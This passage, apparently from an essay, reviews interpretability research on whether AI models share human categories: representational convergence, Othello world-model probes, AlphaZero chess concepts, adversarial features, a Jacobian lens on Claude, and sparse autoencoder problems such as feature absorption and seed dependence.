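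Longer captions do not remove the difference. Koepke and colleagues used another AI model to write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs, then compared how two models ranked the distances between all pairs of items. Agreement between image and language models stopped improving once the captions reached 100 to 250 words, when it was still only 51 to 58 per cent as high as the agreement between image models. The models agree best on a few broad contrasts, since the correlation was 0.75 when the researchers kept only the three main directions of variation in each model and 0.55 when they included the rest.

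The division between broad and fine distinctions is less sharp for ImageNet's own classes. Koepke and colleagues compared class averages and found a correlation of 0.79 between image and language models, about 84 per cent of the correlation between image models, which was at least 0.94. For the order of photographs within a class, the same ratio was 77 to 85 per cent. By that comparison, image and language models agree nearly as well on differences within a class as on differences between classes, for example between two huskies as between huskies and lorries.

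### Shared data and shared designs

Models could agree because of their training data, their design or their builders' aims. Koepke and colleagues attribute the broad agreement between images and text to overlapping internet data. Huh and colleagues mention that researchers often try to build systems that perform as people do, which could lead to human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Researchers also favour designs that run well on available hardware.

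Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested how much similarity a design can produce without training. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 14 language models and to versions of those models with random weights. The average CKA was 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained models. Neighbour overlap was also higher between untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. The untrained models had learned nothing, so their agreement must have come from their designs and from the problems themselves.

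This is strong evidence against treating a high score as a sign of shared knowledge. But it does not show that trained models are similar because of their designs, since training could replace one source of agreement with another. The result also applies best to models that receive the same text, because even an untrained network tends to give similar vectors to problems that share many words. An image network and a language model have no such common input.

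Usama and Chang found other patterns that fit poorly with the idea that models converge on an accurate picture of the world. The trained models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (a CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), although mathematics showed the reverse. They were also much more alike in earlier layers (0.875) than in layers after the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be correct (0.274). The models seem to differ more in how they produce an answer than in how they process the question.

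Overlapping data appears to make models more alike. Usama and Chang cite a 2025 study by Zeyu Li and colleagues that identifies overlap in data and tasks as a cause of similarity. The amount of data matters too. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common English words than about rare ones. Their results suggest that the noise in a word's vector falls with the square root of its frequency, so a word 100 times as common would have about a tenth of the noise. Both explanations predict greater agreement about common words, because more sentences about dogs give a model more evidence both about dogs and about how people write about them.

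Bangachev and colleagues suggest that models could share neighbours without sharing distances because each object has a small number of attributes, which different models encode with different strengths. A husky and a wolf share so many attributes that they remain neighbours under most weightings, while the distance between a husky and a lynx may vary widely. These strengths would serve as the weighting of properties that Watanabe showed similarity requires. As evidence, Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the models' vectors and found that the sparse activations typically matched better across models than the original vectors did. The attributes could still come from either the animals or people's descriptions of them.

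Shi and colleagues prove, for simple models, that learning procedures can cause differences even when the data are the same. In one proof, two contrastive networks with different objectives learn the same order of distances but not the same distances. In another, two copies of a linear autoencoder with different random starting weights learn different distances however much data they receive, unless the training penalises large weights or ties the encoder's weights to the decoder's. When the researchers tested these predictions on more realistic networks, several failed. The proofs still show that two models' distances can differ without any difference in the data or the world behind it.

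### What could separate the explanations

Comparing existing models is a poor way to tell whether their categories match because of the world itself or because of shared human data, since both influences are usually present. Researchers could learn more by training one network on people's animal photographs and another of the same design on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, which record whatever moves in front of them. If the world explains the match, the two networks should represent the same animals as similar nearly as consistently as two networks that were both trained on people's photographs.

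Networks with different designs could also learn from the same misleading data. If several kinds of network learned from the rigged photographs in which every wolf stands in snow, they might all use snow to identify wolves. Their agreement would then come from the set of photographs, despite their different designs.

Some studies compare networks trained with somewhat different human input. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Lenc and Vedaldi used a simple trained layer to connect part of a network trained on ImageNet's objects to part of another trained on photographs of places. The combined network performed well. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones, which fits the evidence that labels have most effect near a network's output. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues used the same technique to show that networks trained without labels align closely with those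 trained with them. Labels therefore cannot explain all the agreement, but people had still chosen and composed the photographs.

Networks partly match the activity of monkeys' neurons, which is harder to attribute to internet data because monkeys do not learn from captions or ImageNet labels. Huh and colleagues suggest that brains and networks face similar problems in extracting structure from images. But they also point out that people train networks on tasks that human vision evolved to do, such as recognising objects, so networks and brains may resemble each other because they serve similar purposes.

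World models, which predict how an environment will change after an action, are the closest approach so far to training without human categories. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained predictors of one design on five simulated environments, including a maze, a rope and a pile of granular material. Each predictor received images through one of several existing image networks, whose weights stayed fixed, and learned without labels to predict that network's encoding of the next frame.

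The researchers compared each predictor with a reference predictor that used a small version of an image network called DINOv2. Some of the image networks already had similar neighbours, so the researchers checked whether the predictors had inherited that similarity. In most cases, the overlap was lower after one pass through the training data than between the image networks. By the tenth pass it had often risen again, although the predictors had not generally become more like their own image networks, so training to predict physical changes had apparently produced new agreement. Predictors that used two other image networks, SigLIP and MAE, became more like the reference in most environments.

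A predictor that used ResNet, an older kind of image network, remained different. It also planned badly, succeeding in 26 per cent of attempts at one pushing task, compared with 90 per cent for the reference. Either its design or its poor performance could explain the difference. The other predictors' scores did not rise steadily with further training.

Li and colleagues therefore show that agreement can develop without category labels, but not that it develops independently of people. The image networks had learned from photographs taken by people, and SigLIP had also learned from captions. The predictors shared a design and, within each environment, learned from the same simulated events. A stronger test would be to train the image networks from scratch on recordings that people had not composed, then compare predictors trained on different recordings of similar events.

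### Similarity and boundaries

Two models can agree about which items are similar and still disagree about where a category ends. Suppose that two networks both place a poodle at 0, a husky at 6, a wolfdog (a dog-wolf cross) at 8 and a wolf at 10. Each animal has the same nearest neighbours in both networks, and the networks' CKA is 1. If the later layers of one network treat everything above 7 as a wolf and those of the other use a threshold of 9, only the first network will classify the wolfdog as a wolf, and the alignment scores won't show this difference.

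The difference matters less for categories with a wide gap between them. If no photograph falls between the huskies and the lorries, any boundary in the gap sorts the photographs the same way. One of the weaker tests in Shi and colleagues' lattice links each item to its neighbours and compares the groups that form. If each item has the same neighbours in two models, the groups must be identical. But real image and language models share fewer than half of their close neighbours, so this guarantee does not apply to them.

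Koepke and colleagues' finding that models agree on broad categories also does not settle whether they arrive at the same categories. They used ImageNet's labels to decide which photographs were in the same class. If two models both separated sled dogs wearing a harness from those without one, regardless of breed, their agreement within each class might rise, but the score would not show that the harness was what divided them. It also would not show what either model's vectors were about.

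A more direct test would use a series of pictures that change gradually from a husky to a wolf. For each network, researchers could look for a point where a small change in the picture causes a large change in the later layers, then intervene on those layers to check that the change affects what the network does. They could then compare where these points fall in networks trained with different labels and with none. A network trained only to tell pictures apart might have no such point. In that case, it would order the animals from husky to wolf without dividing them, and any boundary would come from whoever sorted its activation vectors.

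## What do models represent that human categories miss?

A probe for a human category may be right only most of the time, or it may work only if the researcher makes it more complicated. In either case, she may draw a conclusion about the network that really reflects her choice of category. This happened with a network that learned the board game Othello.

### Black and white, mine and theirs

Two people play Othello on a board of 64 squares, one using black discs and the other white. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour.

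In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of squares, such as A4 and H6, and learned to predict the next one. The lists did not include the colours of the discs, the shape of the board or the rules. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

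Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activation vectors. A linear probe, which fits one direction for each state, was wrong more than 20 per cent of the time at every layer, only a little better than the 27 to 29 per cent for a network with random weights. A nonlinear probe, a small network with two layers, was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer. They concluded that the network represented the board, but in an essentially nonlinear form.

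In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the categories used to probe the same trained network. They labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("theirs"), and a linear probe could then recover the board state almost perfectly.

| Probe | Categories | Accuracy at the best layer |
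|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, theirs, empty | 99.6% |

The linear colour probe fails because colour depends jointly on who owns the disc and whose turn it is. Let *m* be 1 if the disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black when *m* × *t* is 1 and white when it is −1. If the activations encode *m* and *t* along two separate directions, a linear probe can only compute a score of the form *am* + *bt* + *d*:

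| | Black's turn | White's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | black: *a* + *b* + *d* | white: *a* − *b* + *d* |
| Theirs | white: −*a* + *b* + *d* | black: −*a* − *b* + *d* |

The two scores for black add up to 2*d*, and so do the two scores for white. The probe can separate the colours only if it gives both black cases a higher score than both white ones, which is impossible if the totals are equal. The probe can still find the empty squares. A board that fills up during play is about half empty on average, so a probe that found every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 75 per cent of the time. A nonlinear probe can combine ownership and turn to work out the colour, even if the network never does so.

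Colour, ownership and turn are related in the same way as "lusky", "tame" and "canine", so there is no logical reason to treat any one of them as basic. There is a reason to treat ownership as basic in this network, because it has its own direction in the activations and colour apparently does not.

Interventions showed that the network uses the board information that the probes decode. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until their nonlinear probe classified a chosen disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce (0.06 errors, compared with 2.59). Nanda and colleagues got a similar result, 0.10 errors compared with 2.72, just by adding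 a direction from the linear probe to the activation vector at each layer. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors.

These interventions alone do not favour ownership over colour, because on any given turn a disc that changes colour also changes owner, so both methods make the same change to the board. Better evidence for ownership is that a single direction is enough to read or change it on every turn. Some of the network's attention heads, which carry information from earlier moves to later ones, also draw only on the current player's moves or only on the opponent's.

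The task also calls for tracking ownership. The rules are the same for both players, so a network that tracks "mine" and "theirs" can use one method to find legal moves on every turn, whereas one that tracked colour would need two. James would recognise this as a category that serves a purpose, though here the purpose comes from the training objective. But "mine" and "theirs" are also ordinary human categories that any Othello player uses, so the researchers, who first tried colour, had simply picked the wrong human category.

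Even the better categories do not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues increasingly found that the legal moves could be read at an earlier layer than the full board, which suggests that the network does not always work out the board first. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty, perhaps combining whether a square is empty with whether it is at the edge. Changing the directions that represent the board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, so the network seems to use both methods. They were also surprised to find a direction for discs that have just changed colour, which a program that worked out each position from scratch would not need.

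More recent work suggests that the result holds beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on the game. They report matching the models' internal vectors to the board without supervision, with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and finding that the models had learned very similar board features. All seven models learned from records of the same game, so this is stronger evidence about what Othello requires than about what language models would share if their training data differed.

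### Addition by rotation

In Othello, the network and the researchers at least divided the board into the same squares. A network that learns arithmetic can use quantities that do not appear in the usual human method at all. Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too large. The network turned each number into angles around a circle. It then combined the angles using identities such as

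cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

where *w* is a multiple of 2π/113, and gave the highest score to the answer *c* for which a rotation by *a* + *b* followed by a rotation back by *c* ends where it started. It used several values of *w* at once, because with only one, some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. Removing these few frequencies from the network's activations damaged its performance, while removing others did not.

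The network does not need the subtraction step, so a researcher who looked only for that step would have been looking for the wrong thing. Its method was unfamiliar only as a way of adding, though. Sines and rotations are old human mathematics, and Nanda and Chan's group could recognise them because they already knew the trigonometric identities.

### What AlphaZero learned without human games

Games that computers play better than people are a more promising place to look for concepts that people lack. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), Thomas McGrath and colleagues trained probes to detect human chess concepts, many of them taken from the formula that another chess program, Stockfish, used to evaluate positions. The probes found many of these concepts in AlphaZero's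 activations. AlphaZero could not have learned them from human games, so they probably come from chess itself, in which an exposed king is dangerous for any player. But the probes could find only concepts that the researchers had chosen to look for.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that were not on any list. They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Whatever the stronger version had learned late in training was likely to matter there. In each position, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, choosing one line of play and rejecting others. The researchers looked for a direction *v* that separated the chosen line from the rejected ones:

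v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step,

where *z*⁺ is the activation vector for a position in the chosen line and *z*⁻ is the one for the matching position in a rejected line. Many directions can satisfy this, so they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to make most of the entries zero.

Many of the resulting directions represented familiar concepts or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. They first tested whether another network could learn the concept each direction represented. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20 per cent of the time on positions that exemplified the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A concept passed if the student improved, and by more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's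 games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through AlphaZero's network. They kept a direction only if they could rebuild it more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games. This removed a further 27.1 per cent. The filter tests novelty only indirectly, because it compares the positions that come up in games, not what people understand. A concept that grandmasters know well but seldom get the chance to use could pass the filter.

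Four of the world's leading grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
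| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but the percentages are based on few puzzles. The first three players attempted 12 puzzles at each stage and the fourth attempted 16, so the combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 52. The fourth player improved by only one puzzle. The later puzzles may also have been easier, and some of the gain could come from a general sense of how AlphaZero plays rather than from learning the concepts. A comparison group that studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped to separate these two effects. The researchers made that comparison with the student network but not with the grandmasters.

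One of the concepts shows how hard these directions are to put into words. In one example, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where a pawn can attack it, then retreats it to another square. The grandmaster moved the bishop directly to that second square. AlphaZero's detour, which looks like a wasted move, lures the pawn forward and weakens the squares around the enemy king, so that White can later safely give up the queen for two lesser pieces. In a second example of the same concept, White advances a pawn beside its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as a mixture of improving one's own pieces, restricting the opponent's and exploiting weaknesses. The player who studied it solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of the four after it.

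Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero often weights familiar concepts differently from people, giving less importance to the value of the pieces and more to space and activity. Watanabe showed that a learner has to weight properties somehow before it can find any similarities, and a different weighting would lead AlphaZero to group positions that look unrelated to a grandmaster. On this reading, people already have most of the properties AlphaZero uses but don't group positions the way it does.

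The difference in weighting may come from a difference in purpose. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero learned against an opponent as strong as itself, and its training did not reward quick wins. People get tired and play against opponents who make mistakes, so they often choose a simple or safe move, or one that sets the opponent a difficult problem, over the move that would be best against perfect play.

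### Patterns people cannot see

Some image classifiers rely on patterns that people cannot see even when they know where to look. Very slight changes to a picture can make a classifier give the wrong answer, which many researchers had treated as a malfunction. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) tested whether these changes contain information that is useful for classifying ordinary pictures.

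In "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019), Ilyas and colleagues altered each picture in CIFAR-10 so that a trained classifier gave it a different label, such as "cat" for a dog, then relabelled the picture to match. To a person, the results looked like the original pictures with the wrong labels. The researchers trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. When they had chosen the new labels at random, the network was right about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In a harder version, they replaced each class with the next one on the list, so that what a person could see in the training pictures consistently pointed to the wrong label, and the network was still right about 44 per cent of the time.

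The second network had learned to recognise cats from pictures in which nobody could see a cat. The patterns can't just be quirks of the first classifier, because the second network learned them too and they worked on photographs that neither network had seen in training. They are features in the broad sense that they help to predict the label, and human categories clearly miss them.

It is less clear what these patterns reflect. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) asks whether they are real properties of things that only a form of perception unlike ours can detect, or artefacts of the way networks process images. He compares such artefacts to lens flare, the bright shapes that appear when strong light enters a camera. Lens flare is a good sign that a lamp or the sun is nearby, but nothing in the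 scene has that shape. An artefact can be useful for prediction and still be a poor guide to how the world is organised.

Buckner connects the question to Goodman's puzzle about green and grue, because good predictions so far do not settle which properties will keep predicting well. Researchers could get some evidence by changing the camera and the file compression. If a pattern still identified cats, it would more probably be a property of the cats. Either way, the pattern would be a feature of the network if the network used it, since a network can sort its inputs in ways that do not match real divisions in the world.

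### New words for machine concepts

If networks have categories that people lack, ordinary words will describe them badly. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for them. They compare this to Dutch having a word, *gezelligheid*, for a mixture of warmth, cosiness and company that English can describe only at length.

To show how this might work, the researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary. A language model converts each word it receives into a vector. The researchers trained only the vectors for the new words, using preference data (pairs of answers in which one is preferred to the other). They could then use the new words in ordinary prompts. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, another made its answers more varied, and a third stood for the model's own standard of a good answer.

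The first two words convey human concepts to the model, so only the third, which conveys a model concept to humans, bears on what human categories miss. Someone can use it to ask for answers that are good by the model's standard and then study those answers. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a word lets people refer to a concept before they understand it. They add that a new word is likely to succeed only if the concept is just beyond what people already grasp, and cite the chess study as an example.

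They consider the objection that existing words are enough, since a long description can replace a missing word. They accept that such a description may be possible, but reply that it would be too clumsy to combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good reason to want a short name, but it makes the problem one of convenience whenever a description exists. The patterns in Ilyas's pictures are a harder case, since nobody has even a long description of them.

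Hewitt and colleagues also reject the view that larger models will converge on human concepts. They think the gap may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people but will widen as machines overtake them. Better performance alone does not imply a wider gap, because a chess program could win by applying human concepts to millions more positions, as older programs did. Schut and colleagues list sheer computing power among the possible sources of superhuman play.

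### What a model can put into words

A language model already has a vocabulary, so researchers can ask which of its internal states are connected to words at all. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this in several versions of Claude, the language model made by the company Anthropic. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in an activation vector would change what the model is likely to write, now or later. For one layer, they compute

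J = average of ∂h′/∂h,

where *h* is the activation vector at that layer and *h′* is the last layer's vector at the same word or a later one. The average covers a thousand varied texts, which removes effects that depend on one particular context. Multiplying *J* by the table that the model uses to turn its last layer into word scores gives one direction for each token in its vocabulary. To read an activation vector, the researchers list the tokens whose directions score highest.

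The lists often contain words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When the model has to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", *spider* appears in its middle layers. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the *spider* and *ant* directions and changed nothing else, the top answer went from 8 to 6. In a broader test, they made similar swaps between countries, months, animals or numbers in sentences that asked for different facts about them. The answer changed to the right one for the new item in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. So the model can use the same *France* direction to produce the capital, the language and the continent, which is some evidence that the direction corresponds to the human concept and isn't just associated with the word.

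Gurnee and colleagues define an activation vector's J-space component as the part that a few of these directions can rebuild. This component never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. They also took the model's vectors for concepts such as sports or countries and split each into the part inside the J-space and the part outside. The inside part typically held 6 or 7 per cent of the variation. But when they asked the model to think of an item and then name it, swapping the inside parts of two items put the substitute among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the outside parts.

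The model uses much of the information outside the lens without reporting it. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the *Spanish* and *French* directions. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another test, it broke lines of text at the right width although no number appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when it was asked how long the line was. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this unreported use of information to people adjusting their posture without noticing.

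These examples concern what the model can report, which differs from what people have words for. People have words for Spanish and for the width of a line, yet the model seems to track both outside the J-space when it does not need to mention them. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the sparse autoencoder latents furthest from the J-space mostly tracked grammar and low-level bookkeeping. The large share of variation outside the J-space therefore does not measure how much in the model is foreign to human thought.

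Not everything inside the J-space has to be familiar, either. The lens outputs only tokens, nearly all of which come from human writing, so an unfamiliar concept would appear as whichever existing words came closest. The lens already has trouble with some familiar concepts, such as "prompt injection" (an attack that hides instructions in text the model is given to read), which shows up as two separate tokens. At some points the highest-scoring words make no sense to the researchers, who do not know whether these words reflect noise, concepts without a one-token name, or something meaningful that they have failed to recognise.

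### How would anyone recognise an unfamiliar concept?

Researchers counted "mine" and "theirs", the rotations and the chess concepts as discoveries because they could eventually describe or teach them. A concept that nobody could describe or teach would probably look like a failed probe, a senseless list of words or a direction to discard. The known examples therefore cannot show how common unfamiliar concepts are. The 97.6 per cent of chess directions that failed the first filter cannot show this either, since some were noise and others were ordinary concepts the student network already had. Naming features automatically has the same problem, because the program also has to use existing words.

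Researchers can sometimes detect such a concept without describing it, by testing whether another network can learn it. Ilyas's group showed that a network trained on patterns invisible to people could classify new pictures. Schut and colleagues ran the same kind of test with a student network before they approached the grandmasters. This test shows that a concept can be learned, but not that people can learn it. Schut's student network had the same design as its teacher and came from an earlier stage of the same training, so it may have learned easily what would be impossible for a person to learn.

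Researchers can also measure what the known categories leave unexplained. Nanda and colleagues did this when they found that the Othello network predicted legal moves before the board state could be read from its activations. Such gaps can help researchers decide where to look next, though the explanation may be as simple as a shortcut for squares at the edge of the board.

People can also learn a category without having a word for it. The grandmasters received positions and lines of play, not definitions, and James would have said they had a concept if they could recognise a new position as another of the same kind. It is difficult to check that their concept is the same as AlphaZero's. One grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before any lesson, then rejected its move in a later puzzle of the same kind after studying the concept. With four test puzzles for each concept, it is hard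 to tell whether a player has learned AlphaZero's category or a different one that happens to recommend the same moves.

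## How much of what a sparse autoencoder finds comes from the tool?

Training a probe requires a researcher to name a category first, but training a sparse autoencoder does not. She still has to choose the number of latents, how many can be active at once, the autoencoder's design, the training data and the random seed. Each choice can change the features the autoencoder learns, even though the network being studied stays the same.

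### From activation vector to latents and back

A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a list of latent activations *f*, and the decoder uses *f* to build an approximation *x̂* of the original vector:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

*E* and *D* are tables of weights, and *b* and *c* are lists of constants. In the simplest design, σ is ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The columns of *D* are the directions in the dictionary.

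Take a layer with two neurons and a dictionary with three latents: dog, with direction (0.6, 0.8), snow, with (0.8, −0.6), and grass, with (−0.8, 0.6). Snow and grass point in opposite directions because few photographs show both. Suppose that the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder and that all the constants are zero. For a photograph of a dog in snow with activations (7, 1), the encoder computes

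dog: 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5

snow: 0.8 × 7 − 0.6 × 1 = 5

grass: −0.8 × 7 + 0.6 × 1 = −5, which becomes 0.

The decoder adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) to 5 × (0.8, −0.6) and gets (7, 1), so the reconstruction is perfect.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss with two parts:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which is the total activation of the latents multiplied by λ, a strength the researcher sets. If λ is 1, the loss for the photograph is 0 + 10 = 10. The penalty makes activations slightly too weak. If both latents were active at 4.5, the reconstruction would be (6.3, 0.9). The error would be 0.5 and the penalty 9, for a lower total of 9.5. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

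Other designs enforce sparsity differently. TopK keeps the *k* largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, which lets a complicated input use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets any activation below it to zero.

If the dictionary gains a fourth latent for dogs in snow, with direction (0.99, 0.14), that latent can rebuild the photograph on its own with an activation of about 7.07, which reduces the loss from 10 to about 7.07. Training pushes a TopK autoencoder with *k* set to 1 even more strongly towards this latent, because with only the separate latents it would have to drop either the dog or the snow, leaving a squared error of 25. So when dogs often appear in snow, the sparsity constraint favours a combined latent, even if the network encodes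 dogs and snow separately.

### Larger dictionaries

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same problem with coloured shapes. If a network encodes three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, such as blue square, so that each picture activates one latent instead of two. The larger dictionary is sparser, but its latents don't show that the network encodes colour and shape separately.

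To find out what a larger dictionary adds, the researchers trained eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. They then added latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones, a method they called stitching. If adding a latent reduced the reconstruction error, it supplied information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it increased the error, the combined dictionary now represented the same thing twice, and the researchers could instead replace the smaller dictionary's counterparts with the new latent.

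The 1,536-latent autoencoder had 657 latents with no close match in the 768-latent one. One of these latents activated on the phrase "make sure". On text that activated it, the smaller autoencoder's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the larger autoencoder's increase. The smaller autoencoder therefore missed some of what the activations contained, as well as describing the rest more coarsely.

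Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder, which they called a meta-SAE, on the directions in a dictionary to see whether those directions broke down further. It described 49,152 latents using 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. When the researchers showed a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, it picked the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

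This is good evidence that many latents are compounds, but not that the meta-latents are the basic units. The meta-latents accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, and a latent for the Android operating system had Californian cities as one of its parts. Somebody also had to choose the meta-SAE's dictionary size and sparsity limit. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task, much as James's anatomist and histologist divide the same body at different scales. But the anatomist and histologist could accept each other's divisions, whereas a researcher with the smaller dictionary would have missed "make sure" altogether.

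### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries often replace a broad latent with several narrower ones, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. A latent for mathematics might split into one for algebra and one for geometry. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". They don't consider this a serious problem, because a researcher can still identify both latents, and either way of dividing the tokens might be useful.

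They are more concerned about absorption, which can happen when one category contains another. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for dogs and one for huskies. Every husky is a dog, so a photograph of a husky should activate both. But if the husky latent's direction includes some of the dog direction, it can rebuild the photograph alone, and the dog latent can stay at zero. This reduces the sparsity penalty, by the same arithmetic as for dogs in snow. The dog latent is then active on poodles, terriers and collies but not on huskies, and a researcher who looks at the photographs that activate it most will probably still call it "dog".

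Chanin and colleagues looked for real cases using the first letters of words, since the right answer is always known. They used published autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One latent was active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", which activated a latent for that word instead. The "short" latent pointed about a fifth as much as the main latent along the direction a probe had found for initial S, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of that direction.

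The researchers then switched off latents one at a time and measured how strongly the model still preferred S as the first letter of "short". Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. If they removed the initial-S component from that latent beforehand, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The network was therefore using the same direction for "short" as for other S words, and the gap in the main latent came from the autoencoder. This case is unusually clear because the intervention shows whether the network or the autoencoder is responsible for the odd boundary.

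A small simulation supports the explanation. The researchers gave an autoencoder with four latents a set of vectors made from four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one could appear only alongside another, it produced the same kind of gap. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this situation. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and it was more common with larger dictionaries and stricter sparsity. Changing these settings reduced absorption but did not eliminate it. Their detection method required probes for categories they already knew, so it would miss a gap in a category nobody had named.

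The problem also occurs with images. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, say that in a sensible hierarchy of latents, a photograph that activates "tennis racket", for example, should also activate "tennis", usually at least as strongly. They found that existing autoencoders provide a reasonable basis for such hierarchies, but that absorption systematically damages them. Absorption can also be gradual, with "tennis" activating less as "tennis racket" activates more.

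Their requirements come partly from research on how people build taxonomies, and one is that humans should be able to understand every concept in the hierarchy. An autoencoder could fail these requirements because absorption has damaged a hierarchy that the network uses, or because the network never organised tennis that way. Finding out which of these explains a low score requires an intervention like the one on "short".

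### The same data with a different seed

An autoencoder's weights start as random numbers determined by a seed, and most researchers have no reason to prefer one seed to another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed.

The latents have no fixed order, so the researchers paired each latent in one dictionary with a different latent in the other, choosing the set of pairs that was most similar overall. They did this once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and its cosine similarity with that partner was at least 0.7 in each. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) By this standard, two autoencoders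 with about 32,000 latents each, trained on the language model Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent of their latents. Two with about 131,000 latents each, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. When the researchers trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in each had no match in any of the others.

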